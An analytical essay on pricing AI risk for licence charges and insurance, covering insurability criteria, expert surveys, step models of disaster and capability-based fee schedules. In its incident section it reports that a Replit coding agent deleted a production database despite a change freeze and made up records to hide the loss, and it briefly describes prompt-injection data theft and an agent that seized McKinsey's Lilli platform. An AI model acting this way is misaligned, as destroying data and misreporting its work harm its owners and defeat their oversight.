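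A capable system can also prevent accidents. Lior noted in *Insuring AI* that the market expects AI to be safer than people at many jobs, especially driving, and that premiums should then fall. Cybersecurity is a harder case. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, which is very dangerous in a criminal's hands. But Anthropic at first restricted access so that defenders could repair the flaws, and each repair also protects against attackers who don't use AI. The effect on expected loss depends on who gets the ability first, which a capability score does not measure.

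Models of similar capability can also carry quite different risks. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from different companies' models of about the same age and ability, the results varied dramatically. Trout and colleagues attribute most of the variation to the companies' safeguards. A charge based on capability alone would have been about the same for each model.

One of the largest AI losses so far had little to do with the model's capability. Ross (2026) reports for S&P Global that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors after pirating half a million of their books to train its chatbot. A much weaker model trained on the same books would presumably have exposed the company to the same claim.

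Karnow's rule seems more plausible for the worst possible loss than for the typical one. A model that cannot find flaws in an operating system cannot cause a disaster that way, however carelessly people use it, but a model that can find them may still go years without causing any loss. If so, capability is a better guide to the $1 billion event in the example, which nobody can estimate from past losses, than to the $4,000 of ordinary claims.

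### A trial with 153 novices

Dangerous biology is one of the few areas where researchers have tested whether a capable model makes people more capable. Language models already beat experts on some written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such models help beginners in a real laboratory.

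In the trial, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

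Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, although chance could explain the gap. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have detected it only 36% of the time. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

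That interval is too wide to base a price on. Suppose, for illustration, that amateurs attempting to make viruses cause an expected loss of $10 million a year without AI, and that the loss rises in proportion to their success rate. The central estimate would then add $4.2 million a year, but the interval would run from a reduction of $2.6 million to an increase of $16.2 million.

The trial is good evidence that a high score on a biology test does not translate directly into success in the laboratory. Experts and experienced forecasters surveyed for a companion study had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to finish. The trial is weaker evidence about the danger today, because the models are now several generations old and the participants were beginners. A trained biologist might know which questions to ask and notice wrong answers. However, a real attacker would also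 have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the researchers had done for the participants.

### Will the missing data arrive in time?

An insurer can set a price for an opaque system, although Lior named opacity as one of the two obstacles. A motor insurer doesn't know why one driver crashes and another doesn't, but manages well enough with the average crash rate. Opacity becomes a problem when the system changes, because nobody can inspect it to check whether the old rate still applies.

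Lior was optimistic about the other obstacle, the shortage of loss data. Most AI accidents should resemble car crashes or workplace injuries, which are frequent and limited in size, rather than terrorist attacks, which are too rare to produce good statistics. Insurers can start from the claims record of the people a system replaces, such as truck drivers or doctors, and correct the premium at each annual renewal.

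Fire insurance in Britain developed in a similar way. Insurers had set premiums for domestic workshops, and these often failed to cover the losses once textile mills put far more property under one roof. The insurers gathered new information and adjusted, which Lior took as a sign that insurers would adapt to AI as well. But the fire insurers could adjust only because they survived the first losses, and a fund that sets its early charges too low may not survive a $1 billion claim.

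A larger pool produces claims data faster. An insurer needs roughly 400 claims to estimate a claim frequency to within about 10%. The invented pool of 1,000 deployments produces 20 claims a year, so collecting 400 would take 20 years. A pool of 100,000 with the same claim frequency would take about ten weeks.

Twenty years is too slow when developers replace their models within months. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, and argue that conventional actuarial models will always lag behind. Ten weeks might be fast enough, which is a good reason to pool claims data across the industry. Pooling helps much less with the shared event, because if all 100,000 deployments run on one model, a year without disaster is still only one year of evidence about that model.

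Companies also have to be willing to share what they know. Lior expected them to, because an insurer can refuse to pay a customer who hid something important. The insurance consultant Joerg Proeve is less hopeful in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. Customers fear that an insurer will use their data against them in a dispute. Insurers sometimes prefer not to look, because they could face a claim themselves if they find a weakness and do nothing about it. A licensing authority would have an advantage because it could make disclosure a condition of the licence.

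Lior objects to a single registry because it pools unlike risks, and that pooling also affects the price. Suppose half of the 1,000 deployments have careful owners and an expected loss of $1,000 each, while the rest have careless owners and an expected loss of $7,000 each. The average is still $4,000 and the price is still $5,000, so the careful owners pay five times their expected loss. If they can leave, they will, and the insurer must then charge the others $8,750. Compulsory cover would keep everyone in the pool, but the careful owners would still subsidise the careless ones and would have little financial reason to stay careful.

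Trout and colleagues would use tests to tell such owners apart. Performance evaluations estimate how often a system fails in normal use, and red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the system, shows how badly it can fail. The results describe the system as it is today, so they suit a fast-changing technology better than past claims do.

But someone still has to connect the test results to losses. Proeve had seen no public demonstration of the whole chain from a test score to claim frequency, claim size and portfolio risk. The same article quotes a June 2026 report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that current evaluation methods "were not designed for underwriting". The report also warned that insurers who cannot test a model will be "pricing uncertainty rather than risk".

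Cyber insurance offers some encouragement, because it also deals with a threat that keeps changing. In 2020, during a surge of ransomware, the best and worst quartiles of large US cyber insurers had loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums) 74 percentage points apart. Trout and colleagues attribute part of this gap to some insurers selecting customers better and helping them with security. Some of it must also be luck, because ranking insurers by loss ratio would show a gap even if all were equally skilled.

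### What the published incidents add

Developers, journalists and researchers have published many accounts of AI agents going wrong, but these can rarely be used as loss records. Setting a price requires knowing how much each incident cost and how much the agents were used. Trout and colleagues know of few, if any, public databases that give exact costs.

Two of the cases they describe show what is missing. In one, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions to freeze all changes, then made up about 4,000 records to cover the loss. In the other, an autonomous agent exploited a flaw in Lilli, the consultancy McKinsey's internal AI platform, which has more than 40,000 users. Within two hours the agent could read and change the database, including the instructions that governed Lilli's behaviour.

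Neither account estimates the cost of the incident. If the Lilli case led to no claim, an actuary would record it as a zero loss, even though it revealed a way to cause a very large one. Insurers can learn more from such near misses about how severe a future claim could be than about how many claims to expect. They can also learn which failures to test for.

Larger collections have the same limitation. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a companion paper that matched 3,054 public incidents from 2024 to 2026 with the available insurance. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual decline in a model's accuracy as the world changes, but the companion paper found no recorded incident of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent kind of incident. Insurers may not have misjudged drift, since a slow loss of accuracy may never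 make the news. This suggests that a fund that based its charges on public incidents would overcharge for visible failures and undercharge for less visible ones.

Lawsuits are closer to a record of losses because they eventually produce sums of money. US consumers filed about 800 AI-related suits in 2025, up 140% from 2024. But many of these will take years to settle, and by then the developer may have withdrawn the model involved.

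### Which AI risks meet the tests of insurability

Insurers have long used a list of conditions for deciding whether they can cover a risk. Leung and colleagues condensed a well-known version from 1982 into six criteria and applied them to AI in May 2026. The table shows their ratings for four risks:

- Hallucination, meaning false output that a model presents as fact.
- Bias, as when a hiring tool screens out people from a protected group.
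- Data theft through an agent that can read private data, receives text from strangers and can send messages out. An attacker can hide instructions in the text and have the agent send the data.
- Failure of a shared foundation model, the general model on which many companies build their products.

| Criterion | Hallucination | Bias | Data theft through an agent | Failure of a shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
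| Losses occur by chance | Met | Met | Partly | Met |
| Insurers can estimate probability and size | Met | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Losses are independent | Met | Partly | Met | Not met |
| The largest loss has a limit | Met | Met | Met | Not met |
| Customers can afford the premium | Met | Partly | Partly | Not met |
| No deliberate act or loss of care by the insured | Met | Met | Partly | Met |

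The good marks for hallucination need some qualification. Leung and colleagues treat the largest loss as limited because the contract or policy caps what the insurer pays, but that cap does not limit the victim's loss. A fund that promised full compensation could not treat its largest loss as limited for this reason, although Karnow's Registry could have, since he allowed it to cap its payments.

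Losses in the first column of the table can also become correlated. One company's chatbot may invent a refund policy while all the others work correctly. But if an update makes a foundation model hallucinate on certain questions, every company that uses the model will have the problem on the same day, and the risk moves to the last column. Trout and colleagues report that three providers now account for more than 80% of deployments. Lior had expected such common failures to matter less for AI than for cyber insurance because AI systems could run on different platforms, but the market has not developed that way.

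Whether a risk meets these criteria depends on more than the capability of the system. A mediocre model that half the economy relies on fails the test of independence, even though a far better model with a single customer may pass it. A charge based only on capability would therefore ignore how many people depend on the same model, which may matter just as much to the size of the shared loss. Deliberate misuse, like other crime, is hard for insurers to price because criminals choose their targets and change their methods when defences improve.

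### How insurers price AI now, and what they leave out

Most insurers do not price AI separately. More than 90% of their exposure to AI agents in March 2026 was in what the industry calls silent cover, according to Trout and colleagues. Silent cover comes from older policies, such as cyber or general liability insurance, that neither include nor exclude AI. The customer pays nothing extra for the risk, and the insurer may not know it has taken on that risk.

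Insurers that notice the problem often exclude AI. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, has published exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three of them. The broadest stops a company's general liability policy from covering bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. A narrower one excludes only personal and advertising injury, and a third excludes bodily injury and property damage from the cover for products and completed work.

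These exclusions spread quickly. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state-level records of them by the end of July 2026, up from none a year earlier, and 2,369 of those were in force, according to Rosanes in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. Far fewer insurers are involved, because one insurer can file in many states. Phillips (2026), in *Viewpoint*, counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed, though not all of them use the exclusions yet. State regulators approved over 80% of the requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, according to The Information, as cited in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

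The wording of these exclusions can be very broad. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from Big "I", the US association of independent insurance agents, quotes presenters who pointed out that the definitions do not separate a company's own AI tools from services it buys. Phillips warns that an insurer could refuse a claim just because somebody used an AI tool, even if human error was the main cause. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, expects broad exclusions to create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers earn money by arranging cover, so they have reason to dislike exclusions, but the complaint seems fair.

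Some insurers sell cover for risks that others exclude, so an exclusion does not prove that nobody can price the risk. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Where insurers' public material addressed a threat, they claimed to cover it in 53% of cases, left coverage unclear in 27% and excluded it in 20%. These figures come largely from marketing, so they probably overstate what insurers would pay.

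The specialist insurers use quite different methods:

- Munich Re has sold a guarantee of model performance since 2018. It pays if a model falls below an agreed standard, and the price rises with the volume of use.
- The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company tests a system with thousands of simulated attacks before insuring it.
- Testudo, a start-up with backing from the Lloyd's of London insurance market, can quote a price within an hour. It asks which company supplies the underlying model, what the customer uses it for and what kind of business the customer runs, as its chief executive told Ross.
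- Many technology insurers simply add an AI clause to an existing policy and set the premium from revenue, headcount, industry and past claims.

None of these is a charge for capability in Karnow's sense. Testudo's question about the underlying model probably comes closest, but a supplier's name is a crude guide to what a model can do. The market is tiny but growing. Insurance Thought Leadership describes the total premium from dedicated AI liability policies as "immaterial". In November 2026 the insurer Cowbell announced a separate policy for US businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026).

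A regulator cannot yet copy much from the prices these insurers charge. No seller of dedicated AI cover in the study by Leung and colleagues had published how often customers claim or how much the claims cost. Two of the specialists had been selling liability cover for less than two years, and Munich Re keeps its longer record private.

Insurers also keep their prices manageable by refusing to cover the largest losses. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers limits of up to $50 million, and Armilla up to $25 million. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers the combined losses when a shared model fails, and Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude failures of the underlying model for now. In the invented pool, an insurer that followed this advice could leave out the $1 billion event and quote $5,000 per deployment. A licence charge meant to pay for that event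 would have to include it, at a cost of between $100 and $10,000 per deployment.

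## Estimating disasters that have no loss record

When there are no past losses to work from, a charge has to rest on expert judgement, and many of the best-informed experts work for the companies that would pay it. In 2024 Trout proposed a government scheme meant to get honest estimates from them.

### The AI Disaster Insurance Program

Trout's fee on large training runs is one part of the AI Disaster Insurance Program. Every developer that trains a model above the threshold of effective compute would have to join, and the government would cover the cost of specified disasters in return for the fees.

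An agency such as the US Department of Homeland Security first estimates how much harm each kind of disaster would do. About once a year, the government asks experts how likely each one is. A typical question would be how likely a model trained with a given amount of computing power is to lead to a certain disaster within a certain time. Most respondents are independent experts. The developers also take part, and insurers and government agencies may join if they have no conflict of interest. The answers determine the scale of fees until the next survey. A developer that skips a survey may not train a frontier model until the next one, while a developer that has answered several in a row might get a small discount.

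Trout gives no formula for the fee, but the obvious one is the expected loss from all the listed disasters. For example, the experts might estimate that a run of a certain size has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a $100 billion attack on the power grid and a 1 in 20,000 chance of leading to a $1 trillion pandemic. The fee would then be $100 million + $50 million = $150 million.

Estimates of the harm are uncertain too. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off an economic slowdown, so the agency has to decide how much of the indirect loss to count. In Trout's list of published estimates, a catastrophic cyberattack on the United States would cost between $23.8 billion, counting only insured losses, and $1.1 trillion, counting all economic losses over five years. Trout thinks the estimates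 may agree to within a factor of ten once such differences are removed, but a tenfold difference would still turn a fee of $150 million into one of $15 million.

It is also unclear how a developer could lower its fee by being careful. Trout criticises the fees that the US government once charged nuclear operators for a similar guarantee. Each fee was a plant's maximum power multiplied by a fixed number, so once an operator had chosen the size of its plant, no safety measure changed the fee. A survey that covers only computing power would have the same fault. Trout mentions individualised fees, which would solve this, but the survey would then need questions about particular developers and their safeguards.

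### Paying for surprisingly common answers

Forecasters usually get paid according to what happens. This doesn't work for a disaster that may come once in a thousand years, or that would leave nobody alive to be paid. Trout therefore relies on the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Respondents get paid as soon as the survey closes, based on how their answers compare with one another.

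Each respondent picks an answer and also predicts what share of the others will pick each one. An answer then earns everyone who gave it an

information score = log(actual share ÷ geometric mean of the predicted shares).

(For a geometric mean of 100 predictions, multiply them all together and take the hundredth root.) In this invented survey about a $100 billion disaster, 30% of the experts say 1 in 1,000, although they had predicted that only 15% would:

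| Yearly probability | Share who chose it | Share predicted | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 60% | 75% | log 0.8 = −0.22 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 15% | log 2 = 0.69 |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 10% | log 1 = 0 |

The most popular answer loses money here because it was less popular than people expected. A second score rewards accurate predictions, so nobody gains by distorting them. This score is the sum, over all the answers, of the actual share times log(the person's predicted share ÷ actual share). A perfect prediction scores 0, and someone who predicted 75%, 15% and 10% would score −0.07.

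This is meant to make experts honest because people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Suppose that either 60% or 20% of experts have seen private evidence of high risk, and that everybody considers the two cases equally likely beforehand. An expert who has seen such evidence then thinks the 60% case is more likely, and predicts that 50% of experts will say "high". An expert who has seen evidence of low risk predicts 33%. So experts who believe the risk is high also believe that others underestimate how common their view is, and the score rewards answers that are more common than predicted. If everyone else is honest, an expert with evidence of high risk can expect 0.11 points for saying "high" and −0.19 for saying "low".

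Even if experts answer honestly, a regulator must still combine their answers to set a charge, and Trout doesn't say how. In the table, the median answer is 1 in 10,000, which would mean a charge of $10 million a year. The mean is about 1 in 735, which would mean $136 million. Using the most surprisingly common answer would mean $100 million. The choice of method matters more here than most disagreements between individual experts would.

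### When the experts have reasons to lie

The mechanism makes honesty the best policy only if respondents believe that a large enough majority of the others will be honest, and only if they have nothing else to gain from their answers. The theory also assumes that respondents start from the same background beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen. That seems doubtful for AI, where well-informed people disagree about basic matters such as whether an AI system could escape human control.

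Predictions must also come from each person's own knowledge, not a recent poll. If everyone already knew that 30% would say 1 in 1,000, they would all predict 30%, and the score would be log 1 = 0. Trout would therefore forbid participants from surveying experts just before the official survey. But others publish surveys of AI researchers (Trout cites a survey of thousands of authors), and many experts state their estimates publicly, so the ban would probably not be enough.

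Developers have something else to gain, since lower estimates mean lower fees. Trout's bluntest remedy is to raise the payout until it exceeds the saving. In the example with two kinds of evidence, honesty is worth about 0.3 points. If understating the risk saved a developer $3 million in fees, the government would have to pay about $10 million a point to make honesty worthwhile. It could hardly offer that rate to a university professor, who might lose millions on a bad answer, but it could use a separate scale for companies.

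The neater remedy is to ignore a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. A developer that understates the risk then saves money only for its competitors. But this also gives it a reason to exaggerate, because a higher estimate raises its competitors' fees but not its own. Trout counts this incentive as a merit, since it makes an agreement to understate the risk hard to sustain. It would be a merit only if the incentive to exaggerate stays weak, which it might if independent experts greatly outnumber developers. The main difficulty may be finding several hundred people who understand frontier models and have no financial ties to the companies.

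Collusion is harder to deal with. Developers could agree to give low estimates, and Trout would fine them heavily for this and reward whistleblowers. A group that doesn't care about fees could also collude to raise its scores. If 20 of 200 respondents secretly agree on an answer that everyone else expects 2% of respondents to give, the answer's share is 10% and its score is about log 5, or 1.6. That is far more than anyone can expect to score by answering honestly.

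Even an honest developer may underestimate the risks. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argued that the most successful developers are likely to be those that underestimate the risks most, because they hold back least. Their estimates could therefore still be too low even if a mechanism ensured that they reported what they believed.

Trout cites one test of the method, a 2013 paper by Ray Weaver and Prelec, as agreeing with the theory. Weaver and Prelec asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised from a list in which a third of the items were made up. People whose pay depended on their truth-serum score claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items, even when they also had an incentive to exaggerate. This is encouraging because a developer faces a similar conflict. But people generally know whether they recognise a brand, whereas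 an expert choosing between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 may not have a firm belief to report.

This is the main reason to be cautious about using the method for disasters that may never happen. The method can pay people without a disaster, but without one nobody can check their answers, and a mistaken opinion shared by the whole profession will pass every test. Trout wanted more experiments, and wrote in the 2025 article on regulation by insurance that new mechanisms for pricing government cover, such as prediction markets, still needed considerable work.

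### Multiplying the steps

The probability of a whole disaster is hard to estimate directly, so quantitative risk modellers break the disaster into steps, get a figure for each from data or experts, and multiply the figures. Trout expects insurers of catastrophic AI risks to use this method, as nuclear insurers do.

Here is an invented model of a criminal attack that uses AI to shut down a payments network and costs $50 billion:

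| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Groups that try each year | 20 |
| Chance that a group gets past the AI model's safeguards | 30% |
| Chance that it then finds a usable flaw | 10% |
| Chance that defenders fail to stop it in time | 20% |
| Chance that the damage spreads across the network | 5% |

The product is 20 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.006 attacks a year, and the expected loss is $300 million a year.

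People can dispute each line of the calculation separately, which they can't do with a single guess. Security researchers can test how often attackers get past the safeguards, and a developer that halves that figure has a clear case for halving this part of its charge. The calculation also shows where capability affects the estimate. A better model raises the chance of finding a flaw but may also help the defenders, and the calculation can include both effects.

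The errors multiply as well. If each of the five figures could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the expected loss could be anywhere from about $9 million to $9.6 billion. All five are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction, and if the errors are independent, a fairer range is about $64 million to $1.4 billion. But experts who underestimate the risk at one step may well underestimate it at the others, so the wider range is not absurd.

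Steps can also depend on one another. The 10% chance of finding a flaw has to apply to groups that have already beaten the safeguards, and these groups are probably more skilled than the average criminal. If their real chance is 40%, the expected loss is $1.2 billion. Experiments help less than one might hope. The trial with 153 novices measured something very close to a single step in a biological attack, and even that estimate was very uncertain.

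Nuclear power is a rare case in which such a model could later be checked against actual events. The Rasmussen Report, a 1975 study for the US government, modelled chains of equipment failure and human error and put the chance of serious damage to a reactor core at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. A 1981 study inferred from insurers' premiums that they were assuming about 1 in 400. For a country with 100 reactors, that is the difference between an accident every 200 years and one every four years. A 1992 review of actual incidents found that the insurers had been closer, as Trout recounts.

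Part of the gap may exist because insurers judge risk better when their own money is at stake. Trout also notes that insurers add something to their prices for uncertainty, so the 1 in 400 may have been partly a safety margin and not what they believed. Either way, the detailed engineering model's estimate of the risk was fifty times lower than the one implied by the crude market price, which is a good reason not to base a charge on a step-by-step model alone. Such a model includes only the paths to disaster that its builders thought of, so its total is too low if they missed any.

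### A developer's estimate and its reviewers

AI companies have begun to publish risk assessments of their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks the risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, into eight claims. One is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Another is that, if it exists, Anthropic is "somewhat likely" to prevent it from causing a catastrophe.

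This resembles a step model, with phrases in place of numbers. A regulator might reasonably read "very unlikely" as anything from 1% to 10%, and "somewhat likely" to prevent harm as a 25% to 45% chance of failing to prevent it. Multiplying these gives a 0.25% to 4.5% chance of harm, an eighteenfold range that doesn't yet account for how much damage the model would do. The phrases are adequate for arguing that the risk is acceptable, but they were not meant to be used to calculate a charge.

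Anthropic has also changed its ratings. It raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" in its first report to "low" in its second, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also revised a past rating for chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing that for eleven months it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. A charge based on the earlier rating would have been too low for those eleven months because of an honest mistake that no survey of outside experts could have caught.

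In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed Anthropic's estimate of misalignment risk on behalf of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But they thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

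Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions.

Their reason for agreeing matters more for a licence charge than the agreement itself. If limited capability keeps the risk low, the next model has less of that protection, and its charge should rise unless the developer can point to something else that has improved. This is probably the best support so far for Karnow's rule that higher intelligence means higher risk, at least for this kind of disaster. It supports raising the charge but doesn't show by how much. "Low" could mean 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, and reviewers who doubt that the methods would reveal a higher risk cannot set a firm upper limit.

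More access helps only up to a point. In November METR reviewed another part of the same report, on the danger that AI speeds up research too much for people to control, and this time it saw extensive private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that the previous report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject. Even with good access, two sets of specialists could disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, and under a charge with bands that disagreement might be worth many millions of dollars.

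Secrecy makes such disagreements hard to settle in public. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because the evidence could help competitors. Much of it was also open to several interpretations. A competitor that suspected Anthropic was paying too little would have no way to check. Trout's survey has an advantage here, because a developer can report the risk it infers from secret evidence without revealing that evidence.

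A regulator could still base a charge on evidence this weak if it charged for the uncertainty. For a $100 billion disaster, reviewers might think a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year most likely but be unable to rule out 1 in 100. The annual charge would be $10 million at the lower probability and $1 billion at the higher one. If the developer starts near the higher charge and pays less as reviewers become more confident, it has a strong reason to open its records and fund better tests. However, it may also have to pay for uncertainty that nobody yet knows how to reduce. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. METR (2026) had already raised the concern about tests in March, when it reviewed an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6. More testing of the same kind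 would not remove either problem.

### Failures that nobody has listed

All these methods need a list of disasters. Experts can at least argue about the probability of a listed disaster, even if it is very uncertain. A failure that nobody has listed adds nothing to the charge.

Trout calls the two kinds known and unknown unknowns and finds that insurers have handled them very differently. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and came through Covid-19 fairly well. Insurers covering business interruption had not foreseen long lockdowns and took heavy losses. Cyber insurers were also surprised when criminals exploited the sudden move to working from home. Before the September 2001 attacks, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra cost. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price O'Hare Airport in Chicago paid per dollar of cover then rose more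 than 275-fold, although the risk had presumably grown far less.

Which of the two kinds a failure belongs to depends partly on how broadly it is described. Anthropic's report lists undiscovered misalignment, an unknown failure, without saying what it would look like. A regulator could go further and list "any AI accident that costs more than $10 billion", which would cover every accident that large. But a broader entry leaves less to base an estimate on, because nobody can break "any accident" into steps.

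Trout's survey could still ask experts for the chance of any such accident, and the surcharge could be based on the difference between their answer and the total for the listed disasters. If they put the chance at 0.25% a year and the listed disasters add up to 0.20%, the remaining 0.05% is the chance of a failure that nobody has named. At an average cost of $60 billion, the surcharge would be $30 million a year. But this method subtracts one very uncertain number from another. If the experts' answer were 0.22%, the surcharge would fall to $12 million, and at 0.19% it would be negative.

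Incident records offer a firmer basis for smaller failures. I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, developed a method for estimating the chance that the next event will be of a new kind. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of events. If a database holds 200 incidents and 12 of them are the only ones of their kind, about 6% of future incidents should be of a new kind. A regulator could add a surcharge in that proportion if new kinds of incident cost about as much as familiar ones. That assumption is unreasonable for catastrophes. Before 2001, the same calculation for terrorism would not have indicated that a $32.5 billion loss was possible.

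Insurers' quotes are another possible source, because premiums have to cover surprises that the policies fail to exclude. Typical cyber premiums are between 0.05% and 0.5% of the most the policy will pay. When Trout asked insurers about compulsory cover for catastrophic AI risks, their answers suggested premiums of roughly 6% to 10%, for limits of up to a few hundred million dollars. On a $300 million policy that would be $18 million to $30 million, compared with at most $1.5 million at the usual cyber rates. Only part of the difference is for unlisted failures, because it also reflects a lack of competition and listed failures whose probabilities are unknown. Trout expects that insurers would not offer cover much above $500 million, so there would be no market price for the losses a fund would most need to cover.

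The possible size of a loss may be easier to judge than its cause, so Karnow's high premium for access to a power grid makes sense even if no examiner can describe the accident. A surcharge could be a small fixed percentage of the largest loss the system could plausibly cause through the equipment, accounts and people it can reach. The percentage would be a political choice, since no data would show whether 0.1% or 0.01% was right, but either would be better than the zero that the formula gives now.

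Some of the money could pay people to look for disasters missing from the survey. Trout suggests that the law require insurers to search systematically for new threats, perhaps together with the government, as provisions in the US terrorism insurance law do. Any failure they find can be added to the next year's survey, and developers can then start earning discounts for preventing it. Their charges may well rise first, because the charge for the newly listed disaster could exceed the surcharge it replaces.

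## How steeply the charge should rise

Experts can estimate the expected loss for only a few systems at a time, but a licensing authority has to charge every developer. It therefore needs a rate schedule, which sets the charge at each level of capability. If the schedule rises too slowly, the charge can be right for today's models and far too low for next year's.

### Flat, stepped, proportional and steeper schedules

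A schedule needs a scale on which "twice as capable" has a definite meaning. Effective compute and the length of the tasks a model can complete are both suitable, but the Epoch Capabilities Index is not, because its zero point is arbitrary. The table sets a charge of $10 million for a model with a capability of 1 and shows the charges for more capable models under four invented schedules.

| Capability | Flat fee | Steps | Proportional | Rising with the square |
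|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| 2 | $10 million | $10 million | $20 million | $40 million |
| 4 | $10 million | $50 million | $40 million | $160 million |
| 8 | $10 million | $50 million | $80 million | $640 million |
| 16 | $10 million | $250 million | $160 million | $2.56 billion |

A flat fee suits cost recovery if every examination costs about the same, but it gives a developer no reason to stop at a lower capability. A stepped charge requires the regulator only to sort models into bands. It suits a danger that appears fairly suddenly, such as the ability to find unknown flaws in an operating system. However, a small change in a test score near a boundary can change the charge by a large amount.

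The difference between the last two columns matters most. After capability doubles four times, a proportional charge has grown 16-fold. If losses grow with the square of capability, they have grown 256-fold, so a fund that started with the right charge now collects a sixteenth of what it needs. Four doublings would take 16 months at one doubling every four months, the pace Trout and colleagues estimate for task length. If instead losses grow in proportion to capability and the charge grows with its square, the developer pays 16 times the expected loss, and some useful systems will never get built.

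Sammet and Wale considered a steep curve but rejected it. They proposed a "data tax" to slow progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-like abilities). The tax grows with the amount of training data and the number of parameters (the model's weights), so it roughly follows training compute. In their worked example, the tax on ChatGPT is $1 billion, about 200 times the cost of the training run. They chose that figure to deter developers and did not derive it from an expected loss.

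A steep curve could spare small models and make large ones unaffordable, but only if the regulator knows where the danger starts. Suppose the tax is $1 trillion at the size thought necessary for AGI, and someone then builds AGI with half as many parameters. A straight-line tax would fall to $500 billion, which is still prohibitive. An exponential tax might fall by a factor of a million, to $1 million. This is a good argument against exponential curves but a weaker one against a tax that rises with the square of the parameter count, which would still be $250 billion.

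Steeper schedules also reward developers for splitting their training runs. If the charge is the square of the amount of training, one run of 10 units costs 100, while two runs of 5 units cost 25 each. The regulator can prevent this by billing the later run for the difference, 10² − 5² = 75, but it has to know how much training the model had already received. Sammet and Wale point out that with a straight-line charge, the regulator only has to measure the new training.

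To find the true curve, a regulator would need loss records from models of clearly different capability that do the same work with the same permissions and safeguards. It could then calculate

exponent = log(ratio of losses) ÷ log(ratio of capabilities).

The exponent is 1 if a model twice as capable causes twice the losses, and 2 if it causes four times the losses. Comparing losses at companies that upgrade at different times would help to estimate it. Comparing one year's total losses with the next year's would not work, because usage and safeguards change too.

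Even a careful study would probably leave a wide range. An exponent between 1.5 and 2.5 means that losses grow between 64-fold and 1,024-fold over four doublings. The records would consist mostly of ordinary claims, and the curve for disasters may be quite different. The best available evidence on disasters might be trials like the one with 153 novices, repeated with models of several capability levels.

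### Changing behaviour and balancing the fund

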